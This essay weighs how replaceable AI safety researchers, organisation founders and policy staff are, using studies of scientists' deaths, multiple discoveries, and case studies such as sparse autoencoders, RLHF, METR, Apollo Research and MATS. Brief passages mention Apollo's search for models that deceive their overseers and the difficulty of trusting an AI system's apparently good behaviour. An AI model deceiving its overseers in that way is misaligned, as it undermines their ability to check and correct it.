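The more groups are looking for a result, the less each additional group brings it forward. Suppose each group would take ten years on average if it worked alone, and is equally likely to succeed in any month. Two groups would get the first success after five years on average, and three groups after three years and four months, so the third group brings it forward by 20 months. A tenth group would bring it forward by only about 40 days. If only one group is looking and it gives up, nobody finds the result.

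### What happens when a leading scientist dies

To learn what happens without a particular researcher, economists have studied the deaths of eminent scientists in mid-career. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 112 life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They tracked the publications of 5,267 coauthors of these scientists and compared the coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor had lived.

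After a star died, their coauthors' output (weighted toward papers in highly cited journals) fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors, so the combined loss each year equaled the output of two to four typical coauthors, on top of whatever the star would have published.

Output fell most, by 12.2%, for the quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's. It fell no more for coauthors at the star's institution than for those elsewhere. Losing a highly cited star reduced coauthors' output more than losing a less cited one, but losing a star with unusually large grants did not have a larger effect. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, not access to money. An employer who compares a star with the next-best candidate by their own papers would miss the star's effect on other people's work.

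*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a later study, looked at everyone in the star's area of research. It used 452 deaths, including some after long illnesses, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which the dead scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose star was still alive. After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the increase made up for the loss within five years.

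The newcomers also published 38% more papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in biomedicine, but no more in the least cited quarter. Most were established scientists from other subfields, who worked on the usual questions of the star's subfield but drew on different literature. The stars had rarely had formal power to keep them out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess US government health research grants, and three edited journals. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they didn't want to compete with someone so eminent.

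A famous scientist's counterfactual impact may therefore be smaller than their own papers and their help to coauthors suggest, because we have to subtract the work they discouraged. But these counts exclude the scientist's own papers, so they don't show that newcomers made up for those too. The newcomers also presumably did less in the subfields they came from.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI safety is such a field. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so many people could move into a dead scientist's area. AI safety had no comparable pool of researchers for most of its history.

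### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among those dismissed. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody.

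Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used this difference to study the scientists who stayed. He followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who lost departmental colleagues remained as productive as those who did not, even when the lost colleagues had the same specialism. However, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%. This effect came entirely from pairs who had written together in the previous four years. The coauthor figures deserve less weight because they come from a draft, and the abstract of the published version (2012) mentions only the lack of an effect on departmental colleagues.

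The universities still found the dismissed scientists hard to replace and could not fill most of the vacancies straight away. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of scientific staff reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily.

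These are losses to German science. The world lost less, because Einstein and von Neumann carried on working in the United States. In the formula for counterfactual impact, that work is part of *a*, the value of a person's own best alternative. Someone who counts only the damage to Germany overstates the loss, and the head of a safety organisation can make the same mistake when a researcher leaves for another safety organisation.

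### Discoveries made more than once

These studies measure how much research people did. They don't show whether someone else would have made a particular discovery. To judge that, we can look at discoveries that several scientists made independently, which the sociologist Robert Merton called multiples.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough scientists focus on the problem. Two years earlier, he had made the bolder claim, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died that other people later made again.

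Even if someone else would eventually make the same discovery, it could take them decades longer. Cavendish worked out what we now call Ohm's law, which relates voltage to electric current, in 1781 but didn't publish it. Georg Ohm published it in 1827, 46 years later than Cavendish could have.

Merton also thought that discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. We usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders support only one team per problem to avoid duplication, they may get no solution at all. If each team has a 20% chance of solving a problem within five years, five teams have a 67% chance between them and ten have 89%, though the tenth adds less than three percentage points. If at least one of the ten succeeds, there is about a 70% chance that another does too. Frequent duplication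 therefore suggests that one team could have left without much loss.

Merton thought other scientists would eventually make each of a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of scientists to make them all. On his view, a great scientist can therefore be very hard to replace, even if no single discovery depends on them.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's idea on a much larger scale. Merton had a list of 264 multiples, and the largest earlier collection, compiled by hand over a decade, had 1,434. Li and colleagues searched more than 40 million journal articles for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new work without the old. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. Li and colleagues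 found 624 multiples and conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

Their evidence is weaker than that. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, and a list of multiples leaves out every breakthrough that nobody else was close to making. But they also found that problems with many discoverers are much more common than Merton's mathematical model predicts. The model assumed that discoveries were independent, which would make such problems extremely rare. Some problems attract many researchers, so a researcher's replaceability may depend as much on the problem they choose as on their ability.

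### Sparse autoencoders

AI safety has its own example of a multiple. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret because each number can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is another neural network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers then check whether each item, called a feature, corresponds to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They train the autoencoder to minimise

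**(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the features used)**

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Two groups published this method for language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in mid-September, and Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* about three weeks later. If either group had never existed, the field would still have had the basic result within weeks, even if no one else had filled that group's posts.

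The groups reached similar results partly because they started from the same ideas. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied how a network can store more features than it has neurons. That December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that the technique could recover known features from artificial data. Without this earlier work, both 2023 papers might have come much later, which suggests that the people who set up a problem can be hard to replace even if several groups are ready to solve it.

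However, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun had already applied a closely related technique to language models in 2021, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Their paper attracted far less attention than the safety researchers' later work. Merton argued that duplicate discoveries are not a waste, partly because other scientists often overlook a finding the first time. The safety researchers may have contributed more by convincing people that the technique was worth pursuing than by inventing it.

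Something similar happened in 2024, when Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to one of its commercial models in May and OpenAI published results for GPT-4 in June.

Three weeks could still matter if a safety result has to arrive before some dangerous AI system does. Suppose the system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. Bringing the result forward by three weeks then has a 0.6% chance of making it arrive in time when it would otherwise have been too late, compared with 20% for bringing it forward by two years.

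The value of a head start also depends on how useful the result is. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and made research on them a lower priority. If that judgement is right, even a longer head start would have been worth less than people expected in 2023.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

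The likely replacements for the safety researchers who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback were outside AI safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human comparisons. For each comparison, they showed a person two short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second model learned to predict the answers, and the robot learned movements that this model scored highly.

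Researchers at OpenAI later applied the method to language models. By 2022, people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method clearly had commercial value, which led to the worry that it sped up the whole field.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that AI would have progressed at nearly the same speed if the early safety researchers had not worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies could have trained models to imitate good answers, which worked almost as well at the time. As RLHF became more valuable to companies, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. He added that progress after a delay might have been faster and more abrupt once companies noticed what they had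 missed.

Some evidence suggests that other people would have trained language models on human feedback. Several researchers had trained AI systems on human preferences before 2017. That year, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber proposed using people's ratings to improve machine translation, though they tested the idea with simulated ratings. But we can only guess when a company would have combined these ideas to train a large language model, whereas for sparse autoencoders we know when the second paper came out.

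By the same argument, if companies would have developed the method by 2022 anyway, the safety researchers who invented it deserve little credit for making chatbots better behaved, just as they deserve little blame for making them profitable. Christiano's case for the work is instead that researchers needed a basic method before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising an AI system whose work people cannot check. Starting in 2017 gave them several years of practice before the method mattered much commercially.

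This is consistent, because the same head start can be worth a lot to researchers and little to companies. It is also Christiano's assessment of his own work. A critic who thinks delaying AI progress by even a few months would have been very valuable could accept his account of what others would have done without the research and still think it did harm.

### From a few researchers to hundreds of applicants

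Early AI safety researchers had few potential replacements within the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the few AI safety organisations, had about three full-time researchers in 2014. No trained applicants were waiting to replace them, and few academics elsewhere were working on the same questions.

The field then grew quickly. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300, and his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put it at about 600.

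One way to model diminishing returns is to assume that each doubling of the field is equally valuable. The table shows what fraction of a doubling one extra researcher adds. The figure of ten for the early field is a round number for illustration.

| Researchers already in the field | Share of a doubling that one more provides |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 300 | 0.5% |
| 600 | 0.24% |

On this assumption, joining a field of ten makes about 57 times as much difference as joining a field of 600. The first few people work on the most promising questions, so later arrivals find many of those taken. The model could be wrong, though. Some problems may need a large organisation, and the hundredth person could then add more than the tenth. The model also treats everyone as equally able.

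The number of applicants has also grown since 2022. Programmes such as MATS get many more applications than before, and one AI safety organisation received 670 for a single special projects job. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage.

Even with 670 applicants, p may be less than 1, because some organisations prefer an empty post to a bad hire and leave jobs open for months. The number of applicants who could replace you may also be quite small, since CVs can be misleading. One organisation found that people with impressive experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, and recruiters have met applicants who could not discuss the experience described on their own CVs.

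### Junior and senior researchers

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations needed. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and MATS presented the results as impressions, not as a quantitative survey.

Even organisations with money were short of supervisors, so they looked for people who could work independently almost immediately and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but could not get permission to create more posts.

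MATS Research distinguishes "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda, from "Connectors", who start new agendas. Employers still mainly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work.

An invented example shows why juniors and seniors differ so much. A junior does 3 units of work under supervision and half a unit without it. A senior does 10 units of research and adds another 10 by supervising four juniors, who each do 2.5 more units as a result.

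| | v1 | v2 | p | d | Impact, before subtracting a | Share of v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Senior researcher | 20 | 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 80% |

The junior researcher has close competitors, so v2 is high, and they would struggle to find supervision elsewhere, so d is low. The next-best senior researcher would probably be doing useful research already, so d is much higher. Even if the senior post were as easy to fill as the junior one (p = 0.9), the senior researcher would get credit for 64% of the work.

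That figure applies to a senior researcher who would otherwise work outside AI safety. If they move from one safety organisation to another, *a* may be nearly as large as the value of the new post, because their old organisation also needs a supervisor. A better salary offer can therefore move the shortage from one organisation to another without reducing it.

Juniors may also become supervisors in a few years, so an organisation that chooses the more independent of two similar applicants might gain little at first but a lot later. But interviewees thought that three-month research projects were often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week hiring trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. If employers often can't tell after three months, a junior with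 a job offer is unlikely to know how far ahead of the runner-up they will be.

AI companies usually fill jobs that apply safety research to their products with their own engineers, who already know the systems. If an outsider gets the job, the engineer who would otherwise have moved into it may keep making models more capable. For someone who considers that work harmful, d is negative, and the outsider's impact is smaller than the value of their own work.

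MATS Research trains many of the junior researchers whose prospects it describes, so it knows this market well but also has an interest in it. When a reader asked how its 2024 forecasts had turned out, the reply was that nobody had formally checked them, though the types of researcher still seemed useful.

### When the next-best candidate is an AI system

The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans to fall within two to five years. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this change has already begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. In October, it reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code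 contributions in September.

The 26% figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers AI research in general, not just safety. It also does not mean that a quarter of researchers are replaceable, because some of the work Claude leads may consist of small experiments that nobody would have had time to run before.

If the next-best candidate is an AI system, p is close to 1, because a company can start another copy whenever it has enough computing power. The extra copy isn't taken from another employer and would otherwise do no work, so, leaving aside other uses of the computing power, d is 0 and the chain of replacement stops at once. MacAskill's simple comparison, v1 − v2, is then about right. If the junior in the table does 3 units and an AI system would do 2.5 with the same supervision, the junior's impact falls from 1.02 to 0.5. If the system would do 3.5, taking the job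 does more harm than good, at least until the junior improves.

Senior researchers may become harder to replace for the same reason. MATS Research heard that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and leave others to rewrite it later. A senior who can direct ten AI agents as well as four juniors has a higher v1 than before. But if organisations stop hiring juniors, fewer people will get the practice they need to become senior.

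People still have an advantage in choosing what to investigate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. The skills they were weak in are close to what AI safety employers call research taste, the ability to recognise promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance.

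That advantage may not last. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models can complete, half the time, some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of the tasks they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Someone who spends four years on a PhD to become a Connector is betting that AI systems will still be bad at setting research agendas when the PhD ends.

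If AI systems can do the same research, someone who discovers a safety method today may bring it forward by only months instead of years. But AI can also bring dangerous systems closer. In the earlier example, the danger could arrive at any time in the next ten years, and bringing a result forward by two years had a 20% chance of making the difference. If AI makes everything happen five times as fast, the head start shrinks to about five months and the ten years to two, so the chance is still 20%.

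Researchers therefore become more replaceable in this sense only if AI speeds up their kind of safety research more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. AI is likely to help most with research whose results a computer can check, for instance by running a test or measuring a score. It may help much less with judging whether to trust an AI system's apparently good behaviour, since the system doing the research could have the same faults as the one under study.

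## How replaceable were founders of AI safety organisations?

Founders look like the least replaceable people in AI safety. If a researcher turns down a job, someone else can fill the vacancy, but there is no vacancy to fill when a person decides not to start an organisation. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that the question for an employee is how much better they are than a reasonable replacement, while for a founder it is whether the organisation and its jobs would exist at all without them.

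The answer isn't always no. A founder has no next-best candidate to displace, but another person may have been about to start the same thing. The founder also spends money that might have supported another project and hires people who might have done useful work elsewhere. Four questions therefore decide most cases:

1. Was anyone else about to start the same thing?
2. If so, how much later would they have started?
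3. What would the funder have supported instead, and what would the staff have done?
4. What did the founder give up?

Suppose a new organisation does 100 units of good a year. Elsewhere its grants would have done 40 units, its staff 25 and its founder 10, so the gain is 25 units a year. If someone else would have started an equally good organisation two years later, the founder's counterfactual impact is 50 units, however long the organisation lasts. (This assumes that the other person, finding the opening taken, does 10 units of good a year elsewhere, as the founder would have.)

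| What changes | Gain per year | Delay avoided | Founder's impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 2 years | 50 |
| The other founder is only three months behind | 25 | 3 months | 6 |
| The staff would have found no useful work elsewhere | 50 | 2 years | 100 |
| The money would have stayed unspent | 65 | 2 years | 130 |
| The funder would have supported a project twice as good as in the first row | −15 | 2 years | −30 |

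The organisation does its work equally well in every row, but in the last row the world would have been better off if the founder had failed to raise the money.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research are nonprofits that test AI companies' models from outside. METR has mostly measured what models can do without human help, while Apollo began by looking for models that deceive the people overseeing them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2022 she and Paul Christiano started ARC Evals, a project that became the independent organisation METR in December 2023, according to an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues (2023) announced Apollo on 30 May 2023 in *Announcing Apollo Research*.

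Apollo was therefore 5 to 17 months behind Barnes, depending on when in 2022 she started. If Apollo's founders would have done METR's work had METR not existed, she brought outside testing forward by roughly that long.

The true delay could have been shorter. An early METR web page describes an "early-stage, experimental" project at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, with Barnes in charge and Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. If Barnes had declined, they might have asked the next-best candidate to run it, as an employer would when filling a job.

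It could also have been longer, because Apollo's founders had a different plan from METR's. *Announcing Apollo Research* describes Apollo's approach as "narrow and deep" and METR's as "broad and less deep". The founders may have chosen to study deception partly because METR was already covering other dangers, or they may have been interested only in deception. Their accounts don't show which is true.

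AI companies also test their own models, but Barnes told 80,000 Hours that their testers are always rushing to finish before a release, whereas METR can choose the questions it thinks matter most. She described METR as a research group that works out how outside testing could be done, and wanted more specialised organisations to take over the routine work. That suggests METR's methods were harder to replace than its individual tests. METR says it prototyped a way for companies to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. It is unclear how much later they would have done so without METR.

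Apollo's founders thought a second testing team was worth having even if it did nothing distinctive, as long as the two teams' work was somewhat uncorrelated. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. A second team with the same blind spots as the first would add nothing, but if their blind spots are unrelated, the chance that at least one team catches the behaviour rises from 70% to 91%. That gain of 21 percentage points is much smaller than the first team's contribution but still large.

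The two organisations' money came from different places. METR announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists who pool their funding in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The same round supported the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of Argentine forensic anthropologists, so without METR much of this money might have gone to work unrelated to AI. Someone who cares only about AI risk can mostly ignore what that other work may have lost, but someone who also cares about coral reefs has to take it into account.

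Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), AI safety's usual funder, gave Apollo $1,535,480 for start-up costs and $2,178,700 for general support. In autumn 2023, it had only one person working primarily on grants for technical safety research, and she had no team. She wrote that seeding new organisations often led to complications, and that she set a higher bar for it than for funding the same person's training. Apollo may therefore have limited other applicants' chances of funding more by taking up her time than by using grant money.

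Apollo's founders gave up less pay and status than Barnes did, but the work they gave up may have been at least as useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, had been doing a PhD in machine learning and some independent safety research, and working part-time at Epoch AI. The founding team also included Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who had worked on the 2022 experiment with sparse autoencoders and would probably have continued that research elsewhere.

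Hobbhahn thought that the staff a founder later hired would take little away from other safety work. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023), he guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, depending on the standard. He thought most of a new organisation's hires would otherwise have contributed nothing to safety, and some might have gone to make AI more capable. He admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate and that he was biased, having just started an organisation. But in a reply that fits his account, an experienced machine learning engineer who had once led a team described 18 months of rejections from safety organisations. The engineer later added that the post had led to a good position.

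Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for the people it needs. If a new METR employee would otherwise have joined a company's safety team, that team's loss offsets part of METR's gain. This doesn't apply if they would have worked on making models more capable.

### MATS and later training programmes

MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, and Open Philanthropy paid $195,000 towards the first cohort in November 2021. The amounts rose until the third cohort and then fell:

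- Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists $1 million for the second cohort.
- For the third, Open Philanthropy gave $2 million through one charity and another $1.5 million through a second.
- For the fourth, it gave $1.2 million and $0.4 million through the same two charities.

Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records a grant of $457,380 for a London branch, which brings the total to about $6.9 million. The funder had far more money than it was spending at the time, so the mentors' time may have been scarcer than the money.

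MATS lists Ryan Kidd, its chief executive, as a co-founder. He had finished a physics PhD and done independent alignment research for the Stanford group. The grant records don't show who would have run MATS without him and his co-founder, or whether the university group would have kept it going. Kidd credits a workshop in December 2021 and January 2022 with giving him the contacts he needed "to help MATS scale". The first cohort already had its funding by then. If the programme would have existed anyway, his counterfactual impact depends on how much faster or better it grew under him than it would have under another manager.

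Other people were also interested in training researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had helped run recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020, and by September 2023 Hobbhahn could name MLAB, REMIX and ARENA alongside MATS. These programmes focused more on technical skills than on long projects with a mentor, so they would have replaced only part of what MATS did. Some of the later programmes are not independent evidence that someone else would have stepped in, because Kidd co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, which houses safety groups, and advises Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship.

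A new programme today would take few people from MATS, because it could fill its places with those MATS turns away, if enough of them are good. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Kidd reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. It accepted every mentor who applied in 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for the winter 2026 programme.

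The quality of the people MATS accepts is disputed. One critic thought the typical participant had got worse over several cohorts, and that half of recent participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd rejected this and pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. Someone who had been in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more "very incompetent people" in the earlier one. MATS may be producing better engineers who have thought less about the danger. If so, the number of its graduates is a poor measure of its effect on safety.

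### Kidd's case for founders

In the November 2025 post, Kidd argues that AI safety undervalues founders and people who build up the field, compared with researchers and prolific writers. Researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so a talented person who could start an organisation has good reasons to do research instead. He also thinks that people who worry about AI tend to be more cautious and sceptical than typical founders, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back new organisations' growth.

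His main evidence is growth rates from MATS. Applications from mentors are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from fellows (the new researchers) by a factor of 1.8, but the number of researchers working in AI safety is growing by a factor of only 1.25. An earlier version of the post gave 1.5 for mentors.

If it grew by 25% a year, the field would be about six times its present size in eight years. Kidd considers how to make it 10 to 100 times larger in that time, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. He thinks existing organisations can't expand that fast by adding staff one at a time, so the field needs founders who create places for many people at once.

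The gap between these rates could have several causes. People can apply to MATS without being suitable for research, and many apply to other programmes too. Safety organisations could also be short of money or good ideas, though Kidd thinks there are plenty of promising research agendas. His figures for mentors support his case better. If MATS is turning away many capable mentors because it has no room for them, the limit is the size of the programme rather than a shortage of supervisors. But MATS may be rejecting most would-be mentors because they aren't good enough.

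Kidd declares an "obvious" conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and says many of his claims have less support than he would like. The MATS staff page also lists him as an adviser to Halcyon Futures and Catalyze Impact, two of the incubators he recommends.

### Replies to Kidd

The longest reply agrees that many more people should start organisations but finds Kidd's arguments weak. Its author thinks the best organisations were founded by people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem. An ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether its work is useful, but a safety nonprofit mostly hears from funders, so its founder needs to be able to tell good work from bad. Another commenter had trouble thinking of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone replied, "Did apollo have anyone you'd consider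 highly experienced when first starting out?"

Kidd's examples partly support the critics. He notes that many successful founders, including Barnes and Hobbhahn, work in research-heavy roles, and accepts that founders of research organisations should often lead research papers. However, grantmakers may prefer to fund people whose writing they already know. If so, most successful founders would be writers even if writing had no effect on how well they ran their organisations.

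A different objection is that founders can do harm. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI became one of the leading developers of the technology that worries safety researchers. According to the longest reply, young people encouraged to start something "in AI safety" will end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. But this comparison ignores size, and the harm done by one company as large as OpenAI could outweigh the good done by many small nonprofits.

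Training programmes carry a smaller version of this risk. A person who helped with the recruiting workshops of 2018 to 2020 recalled that the participant the workshops had most obviously influenced was persuaded to work on AI safety, then a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. The same person still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm.

Others worried about which organisations people would start. One commenter saw little value in a fifth evaluation company or a fourth interpretability laboratory, and thought people should found organisations to work on problems that everyone else is neglecting. Kidd advises new founders to circulate a one-page pitch and apply to incubators. The commenter feared that these steps lead founders towards ideas other people already recognise as good. Those are also the ideas that another founder is most likely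 to be working on.

Kidd also considers the objection that great founders succeed without help. He answers that Y Combinator, the best-known incubator for technology start-ups, has produced some great companies, and that he would have struggled to expand MATS without the workshop he attended. Established organisations helped METR, Apollo and MATS. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center and MATS at the Stanford group, while Rethink Priorities acted as Apollo's fiscal sponsor, providing a legal home and handling the administration. Their founders might have managed without this help, but more slowly. If great founders would succeed anyway, that is a reason to doubt the value of incubators rather than the value of founders.

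### What incubators have produced

Incubators give new founders advice and contacts, and sometimes money. In 2023 a commenter on Hobbhahn's post wished that AI safety had one like Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Two years later Kidd recommended several, including Halcyon Futures, Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and one run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

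Halcyon has the clearest results. Kidd credits it with helping to launch at least seven organisations: Goodfire (which does interpretability research), Transluce, AIUC, Lucid Computing, Seismic, AVERI and Fathom. He doesn't say what the others he recommends have produced. Seven would be about 5% of the 150 safety organisations he counts, but "helping to launch" could mean anything from making a few introductions to providing most of the early money.

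Some organisations have also grown out of MATS, although it isn't an incubator. Cadenza Labs began as a research group in the third MATS cohort. MATS also mentions an alumnus who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and who now works at the AI Futures Project.

An incubator's counterfactual impact depends on whether its founders would have started their organisations anyway, and how much later. The incubator could find out by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of them start similar organisations within a few months, the incubator adds little beyond any improvements it makes to the organisations it accepts. If most return to their old jobs, it may be responsible for nearly everything its founders achieve.

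Kidd's main critic was much more pessimistic about the organisations on Halcyon's list and offered to bet on how they would turn out, with a small panel to judge the result five years later, in late 2030.

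## How replaceable were policy staff working on AI?

Most government jobs exist whoever applies for them, whereas an organisation's jobs don't exist unless someone founds it. Legislatures and agencies mainly use slot hiring, so the chance that someone else would fill a post is close to 1. Politicians set the number of posts, however many good people apply. *Puppetmasters or Pawns* (Kao and Ji, 2025) notes that a member of the US House of Representatives can employ at most 18 full-time staff, on a fixed budget. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) describes how Republicans won the House in 1994 after promising to cut committee staff by a third. The number of committee staff fell from 1,947 that year to 1,258 the next, and was 1,170 in 2023.

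A policy adviser's replacement may want a different law or know very little about the subject, whereas a doctor's replacement will try to cure the same patients. In October 2026, Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...* that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. In most offices, one person covers AI along with other topics.

The table shows how much this can matter for a hypothetical adviser who would do 10 units of good in a post that someone will certainly fill (p = 1). "Good" here means good by the adviser's own aims.

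| The next-best candidate | v1 | v2 | d | Impact, before subtracting a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same aims and is nearly as able | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Has the same aims but knows little about AI | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Is just as able but works on other issues | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Is just as able and wants the opposite policy | 10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| Wants the opposite policy, and lobbies for it if not hired | 10 | −10 | −8 | 12 |

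In the fourth row, the adviser's counterfactual impact is twice their direct impact, even though someone else would certainly have filled the post. But that figure holds only if the adviser's policy is the better one. An adviser who is only 70% sure of this should expect a counterfactual impact of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20, or 8 units.

Politicians also limit how much two candidates for a staff job can differ. They tend to hire people who agree with them, so the runner-up for an office probably has similar views to yours. Once hired, staff have to follow instructions, and 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* lists having to work on policies you disagree with as a drawback. If the choice of adviser determines only a fifth of the outcome, the 20 units shrink to 4.

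### Evidence from staff who change offices

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) looked for signs that staff affect what politicians do. They used employment records for seven Congresses (two-year terms) between 1997 and 2011, and linked two members if the same aide had worked for both in the current Congress or the previous two. If aides influence members, linked members should behave more alike than their party, seniority and other characteristics predict.

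The strength of a link is the predicted rise in one member's score when the scores of the members linked to them rise by one point. Montgomery and Nyhan measured it for two scores. The first is legislative effectiveness, which is based on how many bills a member introduces and how far those bills get. The second is how liberal or conservative a member's votes are. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals.

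| Outcome | Links through senior staff | Links through senior and policy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative effectiveness | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) |
| Voting record | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Chiefs of staff and legislative directors seem to affect how much a member gets done, while the link in voting appears only when more junior policy staff are included. Both effects are small. The standard deviation of the effectiveness score is about 1.5 points, and a linked colleague who is one standard deviation more effective predicts a gain of less than 0.07 points. By comparison, chairing a committee is associated with a gain of 1.5 to 2.8 points.

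Aides might also move between politicians who were already alike. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan repeated the analysis with lower-level staff, who should have little influence on legislation, and found no link. They also tested members who had not yet shared a senior aide but later would. The link for those members was 0.027, with an interval that included both zero and the original 0.043, so they advise caution about treating the result as cause and effect. The pattern may also not hold elsewhere, since legislators who shared staff in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico did not consistently vote more alike.

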